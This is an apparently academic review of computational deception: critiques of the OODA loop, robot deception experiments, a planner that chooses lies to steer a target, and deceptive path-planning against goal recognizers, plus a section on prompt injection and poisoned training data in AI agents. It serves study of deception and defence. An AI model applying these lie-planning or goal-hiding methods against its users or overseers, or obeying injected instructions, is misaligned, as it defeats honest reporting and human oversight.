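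Brumley and colleagues could reply that the defender misidentified a partial view as a complete one. But to recognize that its view is partial, the defender has to work out what the vehicles it sees imply about vehicles it can't see, and Brumley and colleagues assign that inference to interpretation. If identification includes it too, the two sub-steps are no longer distinct.

In the 2012 monograph, Brumley and colleagues include cases in which a deceiver misleads without sending a false signal. They class "deception by omission", in which a message seems complete but isn't, as a passive form of degradation. They class "spin", in which the deceiver admits an awkward fact and encourages the target to judge it kindly, as subversion of the target's orient phase. Spin fits that category poorly, because they also say that subversion triggers an involuntary response, and a listener who accepts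 a flattering account of the facts seems to respond voluntarily.

The 2006 claim makes more sense if it applies only to corruption. In their 2005 presentation *Misperception, Self-Deception and Information Warfare*, Brumley, Kopp and Korb treat "deception" as another name for the corruption strategy. Corruption is defined as getting the target to accept an imitation as the real thing, so an error at identification follows almost automatically. According to the same presentation, existing biases and flawed methods of analysis can cause errors in the orient phase. A planner that applied the 2006 claim to all deception would search for convincing imitations and overlook ways to mislead by arranging true evidence.

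In the example of the robot's lantern, where the error enters depends on the guard's categories. If the guard's recognition routine labels any moving or unexplained light "robot", the guard has misidentified the lantern. If the routine labels it "lantern", the guard has identified it correctly and goes wrong only when it infers that the robot must be beside it. The guard walks to the same door in both cases. In a simulation, the programmer who writes the list of labels therefore determines which sub-step contains the error.

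False beliefs can also concern the later sub-steps. The forged order in the corridor example changed what the defender thought it had to achieve. *Cutting Through the Tangled Web* links omission to "strategic surprise", a game theory term for cases where a player doesn't know that some option exists. A target in that position may have accurate beliefs about everything it has considered and still never generate the option that would save it.

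### Is there a single loop?

Jim Storr, a British officer, objected that armies don't work in cycles. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, quotes his calculation that a division, a force of many thousands of soldiers, apparently takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to execute it, so its loop should last at least 36 hours. In the 1991 Gulf War, divisions reacted far faster than that. Storr concluded that "there is no OODA loop" and that observation, orientation and action go on continuously, with occasional decisions arising from them.

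Fortitude supports part of this objection. The final target was Hitler, but the deception first had to fool the German intelligence services, which were observing and interpreting on their own schedule. Hitler then observed their report, which was genuine but had false contents. Modelling Germany as a single loop would leave out this handover.

Richards replies that Storr is attacking a simplified picture. The only diagram of the loop that Boyd put into his briefings, reproduced in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, has feedback from decision and action to observation. It also has two paths labelled "implicit guidance and control", one from orientation straight to action and the other from orientation back to observation. A trained person can therefore act without a separate decision, and what a person already believes affects what they look at next. Zager and Zager report that Berndt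 Brehmer concluded from all this feedback that the OODA loop is a model of stages with several loops. On this view, the simple circle is wrong, as Storr argues, but the four functions remain.

The reply defends the diagram well, but Boyd's earlier teaching less well. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd still described a linear process in 1989 and developed the complex version only in the 1990s. Storr also argued that the biographies of fighter aces show almost no sign of repeated cycles in combat. Beakley, in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, answers that pilots bring most of their orientation from training, so the phases happen almost at the same time. That is plausible, but if a loop can be too fast to see, we can't find out whether it exists by watching pilots.

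In a simulation, how the phases are scheduled can change the result. Suppose each phase takes a minute. The defender sees the decoy in the north during its first observe phase, and the real raider comes into view in the south just as that phase ends. A defender that runs its phases in strict order looks again at minute 4 and begins to act on what it sees at minute 7. A defender that keeps watching, and can abandon a cycle when something important changes, notices the raider by minute 2 and begins to act at minute 4. The decoy is the same in both runs, so an analyst who used only the strict version could credit the decoy with three minutes of delay that came from the scheduling.

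Strict order can also make the target too hard to fool. If the defender looks in every direction equally well at the start of each cycle, its belief in a northern attack has no effect on what it sees next. A real defender who expected that attack would probably watch the north more closely and might miss the raider. A designer can correct the first error with shorter cycles or interruptions, but correcting the second requires a path from orientation back to observation. Strict order is still useful for tracing a false belief to the step that produced it, as long as the timing of the deception doesn't decide the outcome.

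### AI agents and inputs they can't trust

Many current AI agents run a language model in a loop of reading information, choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result. Raghavan and Schneier (2025) argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that these agents let adversaries into the loop by design, because the web pages and documents that make them useful may come from anyone. They say that traditional OODA analysis assumed trusted inputs. This is hard to reconcile with Operation Bolo or with Boyd, who listed deception among the ways to disorient an opponent. Their stronger point is that a fighter pilot's opponent had to fool a radar that measured something physical, whereas anyone can write a false claim in a text.

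False information can reach such an agent in the observe phase, through what it reads. It can also already be part of the agent's orientation if someone corrupted the model's training data months before deployment. Stored conversations and other saved data then carry a corrupted input into later cycles. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that stopping a model from making things up isn't enough, because a model that accurately interprets a false document will still produce a false result. The German analysts who worked out where a fictional army group would land had much the same problem.

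Their central example is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction it should follow. Among the four sub-steps, this is an error at identification ("What is it?"). It also resembles subversion, because the text changes what the agent sets out to do. Kopp separates corruption from subversion by distinguishing the message from the program that processes it. But a language model receives its instructions and its information as one stream of text, with no built-in mark of which parts have authority, and Raghavan and Schneier think the problem may be unsolvable in current models for that reason. An agent can also follow an inserted instruction without acquiring any false belief about the outside world, so not every prompt injection is deception in the sense that matters to a planner.

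### Slow effects and effects without false beliefs

People can also have their orientation altered long before a particular decision. The framework in *Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) separates acute effects, which appear within minutes to days, from chronic effects, which accumulate over weeks to years. An acute effect might be a commander's misreading of one incident. A chronic effect changes which sources the commander trusts and which explanations seem likely, which makes later misreadings easier to cause. A model that starts every encounter with the same prior beliefs can't represent chronic effects.

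Rushing and colleagues list acute effects at all four phases, while Brumley and colleagues confine attacks to observe and orient. The two accounts are compatible if Brumley and colleagues are describing where an attack enters the loop and Rushing and colleagues are describing where its effects appear. A false report enters at observe, and it may cause hesitation at decide or a premature move at act. Rushing and colleagues propose measuring how long decisions take and how often they are wrong, instead of counting how many people saw a message. In their example, an adversary floods a task force in the fictional country of Norland with misleading material for 72 hours after an ambiguous incident. The example shows how an analyst would apply the framework, but it provides no evidence that the measures work.

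These measures also include harm that involves no false belief. If the flood of material makes the task force's commander wait a day before moving a convoy, the adversary has gained a day, even if the commander believed none of it.

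## How does a planner choose which false beliefs to create?

Benke and colleagues propose an agent that searches for required beliefs, meaning beliefs that would lead its opponent to act as the agent needs, but they don't specify how the search should work. Two older programs carry out versions of this search. One is for a robot that sends a single false signal, and the other is for an agent that tells several lies to lead its target through a plan.

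### One signal, one decision

Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, imagine a valuable robot on a military base that is about to fall. The robot can hide in the left, centre or right corridor, and an enemy soldier will search only one of them. An outcome matrix lists what each side gets for every combination of hiding place and search. The soldier gets 10 for finding the robot and −10 for missing it, and the robot gets the opposite.

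The robot first checks whether the situation meets the two conditions that Davis later adopted, mutual dependence and conflicting interests. In an earlier paper, *Robot Deception*, Wagner and Arkin (2009) measured these with two scales from social psychology, interdependence and correspondence. Correspondence runs from −1, when the two sides' interests conflict completely, to 1, when they agree. The robot considers deception only when interdependence is above one threshold and correspondence is below another.

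| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between teammates | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Trust, such as lending a friend money | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Pure competition | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |

The two conditions make sense, but Wagner and Arkin seem to have chosen the thresholds to fit their examples. In 2009 they set the interdependence threshold at 0.66, which would exclude pure competition, even though they listed it as a case for deception. In 2011 they used 0.49, which is just low enough to include it.

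They also generated 1,000 matrices with random payoffs, of which 19.1% passed the test. An agent that deceived in those cases got a significantly higher total payoff than one that never deceived, even when its deceptions worked only 80% of the time. In this simulation the deceiver replaced the target's matrix with a false one, so the result concerns how often an ability to deceive would be useful, not whether a robot can have that ability.

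To deceive the soldier, the robot must find a signal that will change where the soldier looks. Suppose it has decided to hide on the left. The soldier's true payoffs are then 10 for searching the left corridor and −10 for searching either of the others. The robot subtracts 20 from the payoff of the search that would hurt it and adds 20 to the rest, which gives −10 for the left and 10 for the centre and right. Wagner and Arkin call the result, which represents what the robot wants the soldier to believe, the induced matrix.

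The robot then predicts how each false signal it can produce would change the soldier's view. It does this with a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to link possible causes to the evidence they produce. In one calculation, heat, sound and tracks in the right corridor make the soldier 93.1% confident that the robot is there. The robot picks the signal whose predicted matrix comes closest to the induced matrix.

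Wagner and Arkin first measured closeness by comparing the matrices number by number. This counted differences that would not affect where the soldier searched, so they switched to comparing how much each search was worth to the soldier on average. Clarke's team drew the same lesson from Abyssinia, that a deceiver needs the target's beliefs to be wrong only in ways that change what the target does.

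The algorithm was tested in a simulated game of hide-and-seek against eight kinds of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision. The hider could leave a heat signature, a sound or a set of tracks. Before each game it asked the seeker up to three questions about its sensors, and the seeker answered truthfully. The hider escaped in 78% of games when it asked nothing and in 95% when it asked all three questions.

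A seeker that searches at random misses the hider two times in three, so the figure to beat is 67%. One kind of seeker in eight had no sensors and could only guess. If all the others followed any signal they could sense, a hider that knew its seeker's sensors would escape with probability

7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 2/3 ≈ 0.96,

which is very close to the result. A hider that chose its signal blindly would have an even chance of choosing one that the seeker could sense, and would escape about 83% of the time, a little more than the 78% observed. The experiment is good evidence that a deceiver should know what its target can perceive. It can't tell us much about targets that doubt what they perceive, because these seekers had no reason to doubt anything.

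Wagner and Arkin then played the game with small wheeled robots. The hider drove towards one hiding place, knocked over coloured markers on the way, and then turned off to another. It escaped in 15 of 20 trials, and would have escaped in about 13 if the seeker had guessed at random. In 7 of the trials, the hider failed to leave the right markers standing and fallen, and the seeker found it in 5 of those. In the other 13, where the markers were as intended, the seeker went to the wrong place every time. Random guessing would produce that result about once in 200 times.

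Each game consists of one signal and one search, and neither side learns from earlier games. Benke and colleagues object that an algorithm for a single action can't model strategic deception. An agent might still use such an algorithm to choose a decoy, but an agent that needs its target to do several things in order has to predict the target's plan.

### Lies that lead a target through a plan

*Deceiving in GOLEM* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis, 1998) studies agents that use deception to get help. GOLEM is a simulated world in which two agents stack blocks and may want to build different towers. An agent can lie about its abilities so that the other does some of the work. Its character affects when it lies. For example, a lazy agent lies to avoid work it could do itself, while a pragmatic one lies only when it has to.

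The deception planner, a program Christian built for his master's thesis, uses the target's goals and beliefs to decide which lies to tell. According to his *Strategic Deception in Agents* (2004), GOLEM does not use them this way.

Christian introduces the problem with the example of a motorist, Danielle, whose car has broken down. As she walks to a petrol station to phone for help, a stranger tells her that the phone there is out of order and offers her the one in his house. The stranger is a serial killer. Danielle's planning goal, which is what she wants, is to have her car towed. The killer's ulterior goal, which is what he wants her to bring about along the way, is for her to be in his house. She would not go there as a favour, so he has to make going there part of her best plan for getting a tow.

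The planner's model of the target has these parts, besides the target's planning goals and the actions it can take:

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Knowledge set, K | Facts the target is certain of and will not believe lies about |
| Belief set, B | Facts the target accepts until the deceiver tells it otherwise |
| Plan metric | The target's way of ranking plans, which in the thesis is always the number of steps |
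| Observation rules | Conditions under which the target will see whether certain facts are true |
| Control cycle | How the target carries out its plan and when it gives up |

Everything in K and B is true at the start. If a fact is in neither set, the target has no view about it and will believe whatever the deceiver says. The deceiver's output is a set F of facts to assert and a set N of facts to deny. Some of these statements may be true. The target then plans from

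(K ∪ B ∪ F) − N,

that is, from everything it knew or believed, plus what the deceiver asserted, minus what the deceiver denied.

An observation rule has a trigger and an effect. For example, the trigger might be that the target is in a certain room, and the effect that it sees everything there. In the control cycle, the target makes the best plan it can and carries it out one step at a time, applying its observation rules as it goes. It stops if it sees that the deceiver said something false or finds that it can't take the next step. A lie therefore has to go undetected only until the ulterior goals are true. The killer doesn't need a working phone, because Danielle won't discover that there isn't one until she is in the house.

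The deception planner first looks for a candidate plan, the plan it wants the target to adopt. This plan would achieve the planning goals if the target's new beliefs were true, and at some point along the way it must make all the ulterior goals true at once. Every action must help achieve the planning goals, since the target has no reason to take a step that serves only the deceiver.

Christian adapted an existing planner, LPG, for this search. LPG begins with an empty plan and picks a precondition that nothing in the plan yet satisfies. It tries out the actions that would satisfy it, keeps the version of the plan with the lowest estimated cost, and repeats. The deception planner adds two terms to the estimate:

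cost = 1 + conflicts between actions + unsatisfied preconditions + distance to the ulterior goals + exposed lies

Each term after the first has its own weight. The distance to the ulterior goals is the number of actions needed to connect them to a precondition the plan still has to satisfy. If no chain of actions can connect them, the distance is infinite and the planner rejects the plan.

The planner can also satisfy a precondition with a lie. An action that depends on a lie will fail when the target tries it, so the planner must schedule it after the ulterior goals are achieved. Until then, the planner must also prevent any observation rule that would expose the lie from triggering. The last term in the estimate counts the extra actions this would take.

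A candidate plan fails if the target prefers another plan. A competing plan achieves the planning goals at least as well by the target's metric, but it misses the ulterior goals or exposes a lie too early. Danielle's competing plan is to use the phone at the petrol station. To find such plans, the deceiver runs an ordinary planner on what the target would believe after hearing its statements. When the deceiver finds one, it looks for a belief that the plan depends on and that it can safely deny, adds the denial to its statements, and searches again. If no safe lie would spoil the competing plan, the deceiver has to change the candidate plan.

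### A key and five rooms

Christian works through an example with five rooms. Doors connect the start room to room A, room A to room B, and room B to the goal room. A door also leads from room A to a side room, which has no other exit. The target is in the start room and wants to be in the goal room with the key, which is in room A. The deceiver wants the target to be in the side room with the key.

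The target can move through a door or pick up an object in the same room. It believes that all the real doors exist, but the deceiver can convince it that a door doesn't exist if it can't currently see that door. It doesn't know where the key is. It always observes its own position, what it is carrying, and everything in its current room, including the doors.

If the deceiver told the target only where the key was, the target would go to room A, take the key, and go through room B to the goal room. This takes four steps and never touches the side room. The deceiver finds a better plan for its own purposes by working backwards:

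1. The target must end up in the goal room, so the planner considers entering it from each of the other rooms. LPG's own estimate slightly favours the others over the side room, at 12.38 against 12.50. The distance to the ulterior goals adds 2 to the others and only 1 to the side room, so the planner chooses the side room. (The printed log of the run has different scores but the same choice.)
2. The target must get into the side room. The planner chooses the real door from room A, because any other way in would depend on a lie and would fail before the target got there.
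3. The target must get into room A, which it can do from the start room.
4. The last move needs a door between the side room and the goal room. There isn't one, so the planner adds a lie. The target could discover it only from inside one of those two rooms, and by the time it enters the side room the deceiver will have what it wants.
5. The target must pick up the key. The planner compares eight ways of fitting this in and chooses to have the target take the key in room A before moving on.

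The candidate plan is to go to room A, take the key, go to the side room, and then go to the goal room. The last step is impossible, but the target will find that out too late.

This plan also has four steps, so the honest route through room B competes with the candidate plan. A target that ranks plans by length could choose either. The deceiver can't deny the door between rooms A and B, because the target will see that door when it enters room A, before it reaches the side room. But the candidate plan never goes through room B, so the deceiver can safely deny that room B has a door to the goal room. The deceiver then searches again and finds no other competing plan.

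| Fact | True? | What the target thought | What the deceiver says |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in room A | Yes | Nothing | It is there |
| The side room has a door to the goal room | No | Nothing | It has |
| Room B has a door to the goal room | Yes | That it has | It hasn't |

The lie about the false door makes the candidate plan seem possible to the target, and the denial of the real door hides the alternative. With only the first lie, the target might still have gone through room B. The true statement about the key also matters, because without it the target could not have made either plan.

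### What the planner takes for granted

The example comes from an actual run, but Christian did not evaluate the planner beyond this. He writes that it succeeded "in a significant number of cases" but gives no figures. For future work, he proposes running it on randomly generated problems, comparing its lies with those people would tell in the same situation, and asking people whether its lies would work. He argues that standard planning problems are hard to adapt for such tests because someone has to add ulterior goals, observation rules and a state of knowledge for the target, and these additions largely determine whether deception is possible.

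The deceiver's options depend heavily on which facts it puts in the knowledge set. Suppose the target had walked from room B to the goal room the day before and was certain of the door. The deceiver could no longer deny it, so the honest route would remain as short as the candidate plan. No candidate plan could be shorter, since the target has to enter room A, take the key, enter the side room and leave for the goal room. At best for the deceiver, the target would happen to choose the side-room route over the equally short honest one. Christian points out that a target with enough knowledge can't be led astray at all.

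The planner also assumes that the target will believe any statement about a fact outside its knowledge set. Christian leaves it to another system to judge which lies are believable, and suggests that Mouth of Truth might help. *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* (De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues, 2003) describes this program, which represents beliefs as probabilities. It chooses what to say by estimating how far a statement would weaken one of the target's beliefs or lead it to infer something false. For example, someone convinced that it has just rained will probably conclude that the ground is wet. The program also favours statements that are safe for the deceiver, such as professing uncertainty, which is hard to disprove. The two programs would work well together, with the planner determining what the target must believe and Mouth of Truth determining how to persuade it.

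Christian's target makes no inferences from what it hears. After the second lie, it believes it could walk from the goal room to room B but not from room B to the goal room, because the deceiver denied the door only in the second direction. A person would probably find this odd. Christian suggests adding rules for deduction, which would make the target more realistic and give it more ways to catch the deceiver.

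In planning, by contrast, the target always finds the shortest plan. The deceiver uses a planner that gives up some quality for speed, so it may overlook a competing plan that the target will find. In the five-room example, the deceiver's final search ran out of time, but we can check by hand that it missed nothing, because the target now believes the side room is the only way into the goal room. We could not be as sure in a larger problem. A target that plans badly would also be a problem, since it might never find the plan the deceiver had prepared for it.

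### Can it work against an enemy?

A conflict of interests alone does not make the deception planner unsuitable. Benke and colleagues object that the planner can't handle directly opposed goals because it looks for a plan that achieves the goals of both sides, but the plan has to achieve the target's goals only in the world as the target believes it to be. The target in the five rooms never reaches the goal room, and Danielle's interests are almost completely opposed to the killer's.

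The objection holds when the deceiver's stated goal is the exact opposite of the target's. In the two-corridor example, suppose the raider's ulterior goal is for the raid to succeed and the defender's planning goal is for it to fail. No plan to prevent the raid can include a successful raid, so the search finds nothing. The raider can avoid this by choosing as its ulterior goal that the defender is in the north corridor. The defender is willing to go there if it expects to catch the raider. Going north is therefore a permissive behaviour, so the relaxed planning problem that Benke and colleagues propose could supply the ulterior goal that Christian's planner needs.

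Competing plans matter at least as much against an enemy. Suppose the two corridors start from a junction, and a defender waiting there can reach either in time. A decoy convinces the defender that the raider is in the north. The defender could go north, but waiting at the junction would stop a northern raid just as well. The raider therefore needs to create a second false belief, perhaps that the door from the junction to the north corridor is jammed. A deceiver that stopped once the defender believed in a northern raid would miss the need for this second belief.

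The more serious difficulty is that an enemy is suspicious of the information it receives. Danielle has no particular reason to distrust a passer-by, but a defender would not believe anything a raider said. The raider could use decoys and forged orders instead of statements, but these work only some of the time, and Christian's planner has no probabilities to weigh them with. An enemy may also reason about what the deceiver wants it to believe, which requires a model of nested beliefs.

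Enemies also plan for each other's moves, but Christian's target plans as if nobody else will act. He contrasts this with minimax, a method for playing games in which each side expects the other to make its best move. A minimax opponent has no fixed list of steps for the deceiver to undermine, because its next move depends on the deceiver's. *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) addresses this case with hypergames, in which the players may have different views of the game. The deceiver models how its adversary's view changes during play and chooses actions that influence that view. Unlike Christian's planner, the method also includes a check that warns the deceiver when its model of the adversary may be wrong.

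## How can an agent hide its goal while moving towards it?

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) addresses the problem of finding a path that keeps an observer from working out an agent's destination for as long as possible. In its introductory example, a convoy is driving an important passenger to one of five possible places. An assassin's controller is watching and will send the assassin ahead as soon as the destination becomes clear. Unlike Christian's deceiver, the convoy can't tell the controller anything, so it has to deceive through its choice of route.

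The controller correctly sees every turn the convoy takes, so it can be misled only about the destination it infers from those turns. The convoy therefore needs a model of how the controller makes that inference.

### How an observer ranks the possible goals

Most of these models assume that agents try not to waste effort. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) uses this assumption to recognise an agent's goal with only an ordinary planner. For each possible goal, the observer finds the least effort needed to reach it with a plan that includes the actions seen so far, and the least effort needed with a plan that doesn't. It then subtracts the second amount from the first. If the observer has no other reason to favour any goal, the goal with the lowest difference is the most probable.

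An earlier version of the method kept only those goals for which the observed actions fitted an optimal plan, so a single wasted step could rule out every goal. The 2010 version tolerates wasted steps. In one example, an agent wanders across a grid with six possible goals and never follows a shortest path to any of them. The observer favours three goals at first, then one of those three and a fourth, and finally the one where the agent ends up. The method can also identify a goal early, at least when the agent isn't trying to hide it. In delivery problems with ten possible goals and no such deception, an observer that saw 30% of the agent's actions always had the real goal among its most likely candidates, and rarely had any others among them.

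Masters and Sardina found a simpler formula for movement across a map. Let optc(x, y) be the cost of the cheapest path from x to y. If the agent started at s and is now at n, the cost difference for a possible goal g is

optc(n, g) − optc(s, g).

This difference is the change in the agent's remaining cost since it set out, so it is negative if the agent has come closer to g. The goal with the lowest difference is again the most probable.

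The formula for ranking an agent's possible goals uses only the agent's starting point and current position. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, describe a traveller who criss-crosses an airport to buy a newspaper, get coffee and use the bathroom. An observer can ignore this route and rank the boarding gates from where the traveller came in and where the traveller is now. The observer can even work out the ranking for every spot in the airport before the traveller arrives.

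The deceiver can make the same calculation. For each position on the map, it can work out which goal the observer would think most likely, and then plan a path through positions where that goal is not its real one.

### When does a path stop being deceptive?

Masters and Sardina define a truthful step as one where the observer considers the real goal more probable than any other. Every other step is deceptive, including one where the real goal ties with a false one. After the last deceptive point on a path, the observer considers the real goal the most probable at every remaining step.

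A planner could try to make this point come as many steps into the path as possible, but an agent could achieve that by walking in circles. Counting steps can also favour the wrong path. Suppose one path is deceptive for 312 steps and then has 200 truthful ones, while another is deceptive for 203 steps and has 10 truthful ones. The first deceives for longer, but the second brings the agent much closer to its goal before the observer catches on. Masters and Sardina therefore measure path completion, which is the progress the agent has made towards its real goal:

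optc(s, g) − optc(n, g).

They call path completion at the last deceptive point the extent of the deception. They also define its density, which is higher when a path has fewer truthful steps, and its magnitude, which describes how wrong or uncertain the observer is at a single step. For showing the false, the magnitude is the gap between the probabilities of the leading false goal and the real one. For hiding the true, it is Shannon's entropy, −Σ P log₂ P, summed over the possible goals. Two equally likely goals give 1 bit, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.47. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make the measure fall as the observer became less certain.)

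Close to the real goal, no detour helps. The radius of maximum probability is the distance from the real goal within which every step is truthful. To calculate it, let a be the cost of the cheapest path from the start to the real goal, b the cost from the start to a false goal, and c the cost between the two goals. Somewhere on the cheapest path between the goals, the observer's ranking flips. If this point is at distance r from the real goal, it is at distance c − r from the false one. The two cost differences are equal there, so

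r − a = (c − r) − b

r = (c + a − b) / 2.

If the agent is closer to the real goal than r, it must be further from the false goal than c − r, because otherwise there would be a path between the goals that cost less than c, the cost of the cheapest one. The real goal then has the lower cost difference, so the step is truthful. With several false goals, the planner calculates r for each and takes the smallest. A map made of separate points may have no point at exactly this distance, so the formula gives a lower bound on the radius.

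For example, if a = 10, b = 8 and c = 6, then r = (6 + 10 − 8) / 2 = 4. At the flip point, the cost difference is −6 for both the real goal (4 − 10) and the false one (2 − 8). The deception can therefore last for at most 6 of the 10 units of progress, however long the agent's path is.

On open ground, these three distances form a right-angled triangle. The direct route to the real goal is 10 units long, and the route through the false goal is 14. The agent can also walk straight to the flip point and then turn towards the real goal, which takes about 12.2 units. Both detours deceive the observer until the agent is 4 units from its real goal, so visiting the false goal adds 1.8 units without prolonging the deception.

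### Four routes on fifty maps

Masters and Sardina tested four ways of planning a deceptive path. The simplest goes to a false goal first and then to the real one. In a pencil-and-paper study by Jian and colleagues, people drew a path as if they were under surveillance, and one of their 38 strategies was also to head straight for a decoy.

The second method takes the optimal path to the flip point and then turns towards the real goal. The third does the same but favours positions closer to the false goal where it has a choice. The fourth also aims for the flip point, but its search excludes every truthful position on the way.

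The 50 test problems used maps from computer games, and each had one real goal and three false ones. The table shows the percentage of paths that were deceptive at various stages on the way to the radius of maximum probability.

| Path | Average cost | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal path | 215.9 | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| False goal first | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
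| Direct to flip point | 245.2 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Flip point, favouring false goal | 245.6 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Flip point, pruned | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The perfect scores follow from how the planners work. The pruned search rejects every position where this observer would correctly identify the real goal, and an agent on an optimal path to a false goal always makes that goal look at least as likely as the real one. The path costs are therefore more informative. Complete deception up to the radius raised path cost 74% above the optimum when the agent visited a false goal, but only 15% when it used the pruned search. The pruned search took thousands of times as long to compute as an ordinary one, mainly because it recalculated the observer's ranking at each position. Calculating the rankings in advance would avoid most of this delay.

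The two methods that need less computation were less reliable, and the triangle helps to explain why. The straight line from the start to the flip point is deceptive all the way, but if the real and false goals swap places, the straight line to the new flip point is truthful everywhere between its two ends. An agent that heads straight for the flip point may therefore reveal its real goal, hide it again just before the turn, and then reveal it for good.

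Even the optimal path was deceptive at the halfway stage in 40% of the problems, although it wasn't planned to mislead. Under definitions of deception that require intention, these agents misled the observer but did not deceive it. A deceptive planner's results are therefore best compared with an honest agent's on the same map, rather than with a baseline of zero.

Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer that doesn't expect deception. They note that a person who saw the agent reach a false goal and walk on would know at once that it was going somewhere else. But their formula doesn't account for the visit, so it still favours the false goal until the agent reaches the flip point. Later work uses less naive observers. The observer in Masters and Sardina's *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019) becomes less confident when an agent behaves inefficiently, and the one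 in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) learns from repeated encounters.

### Plans that aren't journeys

A robot that stacks lettered blocks to spell a word also reveals its goal as it works, but it has no map on which to draw a radius. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) presents twelve methods that work for any problem a classical planner can handle. They all send the agent to an intermediate state before it pursues its real goal, and they differ in how they choose that state.

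Four of the methods use landmarks, which are conditions that any plan must meet to reach a goal. If a goal is behind a locked door, for example, having the key is a landmark for it. In the first method, the agent finds the false goal that shares the most landmarks with its real goal and achieves that false goal first. In the second, it achieves only the shared landmarks before turning to those that only the real goal needs. The third adds a step in between, in which the agent achieves the landmarks that only the false goal needs. The fourth orders the real goal's landmarks, starting with those shared by the most possible goals.

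The other eight methods use centroids and minimum covering states. A centroid has the lowest average cost to the possible goals, and a minimum covering state has the lowest maximum cost. In one example, a state that is 1, 3 and 5 steps from three goals is a centroid, and a state that is 3 steps from each of them is a minimum covering state. An agent that goes to either state first gives the observer little evidence about which goal is real. To draw attention away from the real goal, the planner can leave that goal out when calculating the centroid or covering state. It can also consider only the real goal and the goal closest to the start, or look for a state as far from the goals as possible.

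### Does ambiguity count as deception?

Masters and Sardina count a step as deceptive if the observer can't tell whether the agent is pursuing its real goal or a false one. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) makes ambiguity the planner's only aim. The planner searches for plans whose observable effects remain consistent with several goals at once.

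Price and colleagues disagree that an agent deceives an observer by keeping it unsure of the goal. They argue that an observer who believes the real goal is one of several possible goals has a correct belief. They therefore call an action truthful if it could be the first step of an optimal plan from the current state to the real goal, even if it could equally be the first step towards another goal. An action is deceptive only if no optimal plan for the real goal begins with it. Some philosophers similarly deny that keeping someone ignorant is deception.

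The distinction between creating a false belief and creating uncertainty matters less to an agent that only wants to get past its opponent. Masters and Sardina cite João Hespanha's argument that an observer who doesn't know what to believe must act as if it had seen nothing. They describe drones that apply this idea while scouting a route for ground forces. The drones fly over every road that could carry military traffic, so the defender forms no false belief about the route but learns nothing from watching them and has to guess.

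A drawback of this definition is that it depends only on the agent's plan and ignores what the observer believes, so an action can count as truthful while the observer is completely wrong. If a false goal lies on the shortest route to the real one, an agent on that route takes only truthful actions, even if the observer is sure it will stop at the false goal.

### What does the deception score measure?

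Price and colleagues score a whole plan by dividing the share of its actions that are deceptive by the share of its cost that goes beyond the cost of an optimal plan. A high score therefore means many deceptive actions for little additional cost. Optimal plans score 0.

Suppose an agent crosses an open grid, where it can move in four directions and each move costs 1. The optimal plan costs 10. The agent's actual plan costs 16 and includes three wrong moves, which take it away from the goal:

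deceptive share of actions = 3 / 16 = 0.1875

additional share of cost = (16 − 10) / 16 = 0.375

score = 0.1875 / 0.375 = 0.5.

Every other detour on an open four-way grid also scores 0.5. Price and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their definitions. Each move changes the distance to the goal by exactly 1. After a wrong move, the agent needs one more move to get back to the distance it was at before, so each wrong move adds 2 to the cost of the plan. The lengths cancel out, and a plan with w wrong moves has a score of w / 2w = 0.5. The agent could walk right up to a false goal or into an empty corner, and the score would be the same. (The paper prints scores of 0.8 for three plans on a grid of this kind, each with one wrong move and an optimal cost of 6. By its own definitions, they should be 1/8 divided by 2/8, or 0.5.)

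Scores can vary in other problems because some wrong actions take fewer steps to make up for. Picking up an unneeded key, for example, adds one action instead of two, because the agent doesn't have to put the key down again. Four example plans with keys and padlocks score between 0.58 and 0.67. The score therefore reflects how many actions an agent needs to recover from a mistake, and has little to do with what the mistake leads an observer to think.

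### Which methods fooled the recognizers?

Price and colleagues also tested the plans on two goal-recognition programs, one of which used landmarks itself. They measured how much of each plan passed while the program failed to rank the real goal first. They ran ten problems in each of three domains, which were block stacking, delivery by truck and aeroplane, and a grid with keys and padlocks. These are some of the average results for the delivery problems:

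| Method | Plan cost | Score | Recognizer without landmarks fails | Recognizer with landmarks fails | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 13.7 | 0 | 44% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Closest false goal first | 21.3 | 0.72 | 90% | 91% | 2.64 |
| Goal with most shared landmarks first | 22.3 | 0.72 | 90% | 91% | 1.38 |
| Centroid of real goal and goal closest to start | 18.4 | 0.83 | 65% | 56% | 150 |
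| Covering state of real goal and goal closest to start | 16.0 | 0.85 | 69% | 54% | 65.9 |

Price and colleagues conclude that centroids and covering states performed best on the delivery problems. These methods had the highest scores, but the recognizers failed for much longer on plans that first achieved a false goal. The choice of method depends on the agent's limits on plan cost and computing time. The covering-state plan's cost was 17% above optimal, compared with 63% for the plan based on shared landmarks. The centroid and covering-state methods took much longer to compute, which could matter for an agent that has to plan during a mission.

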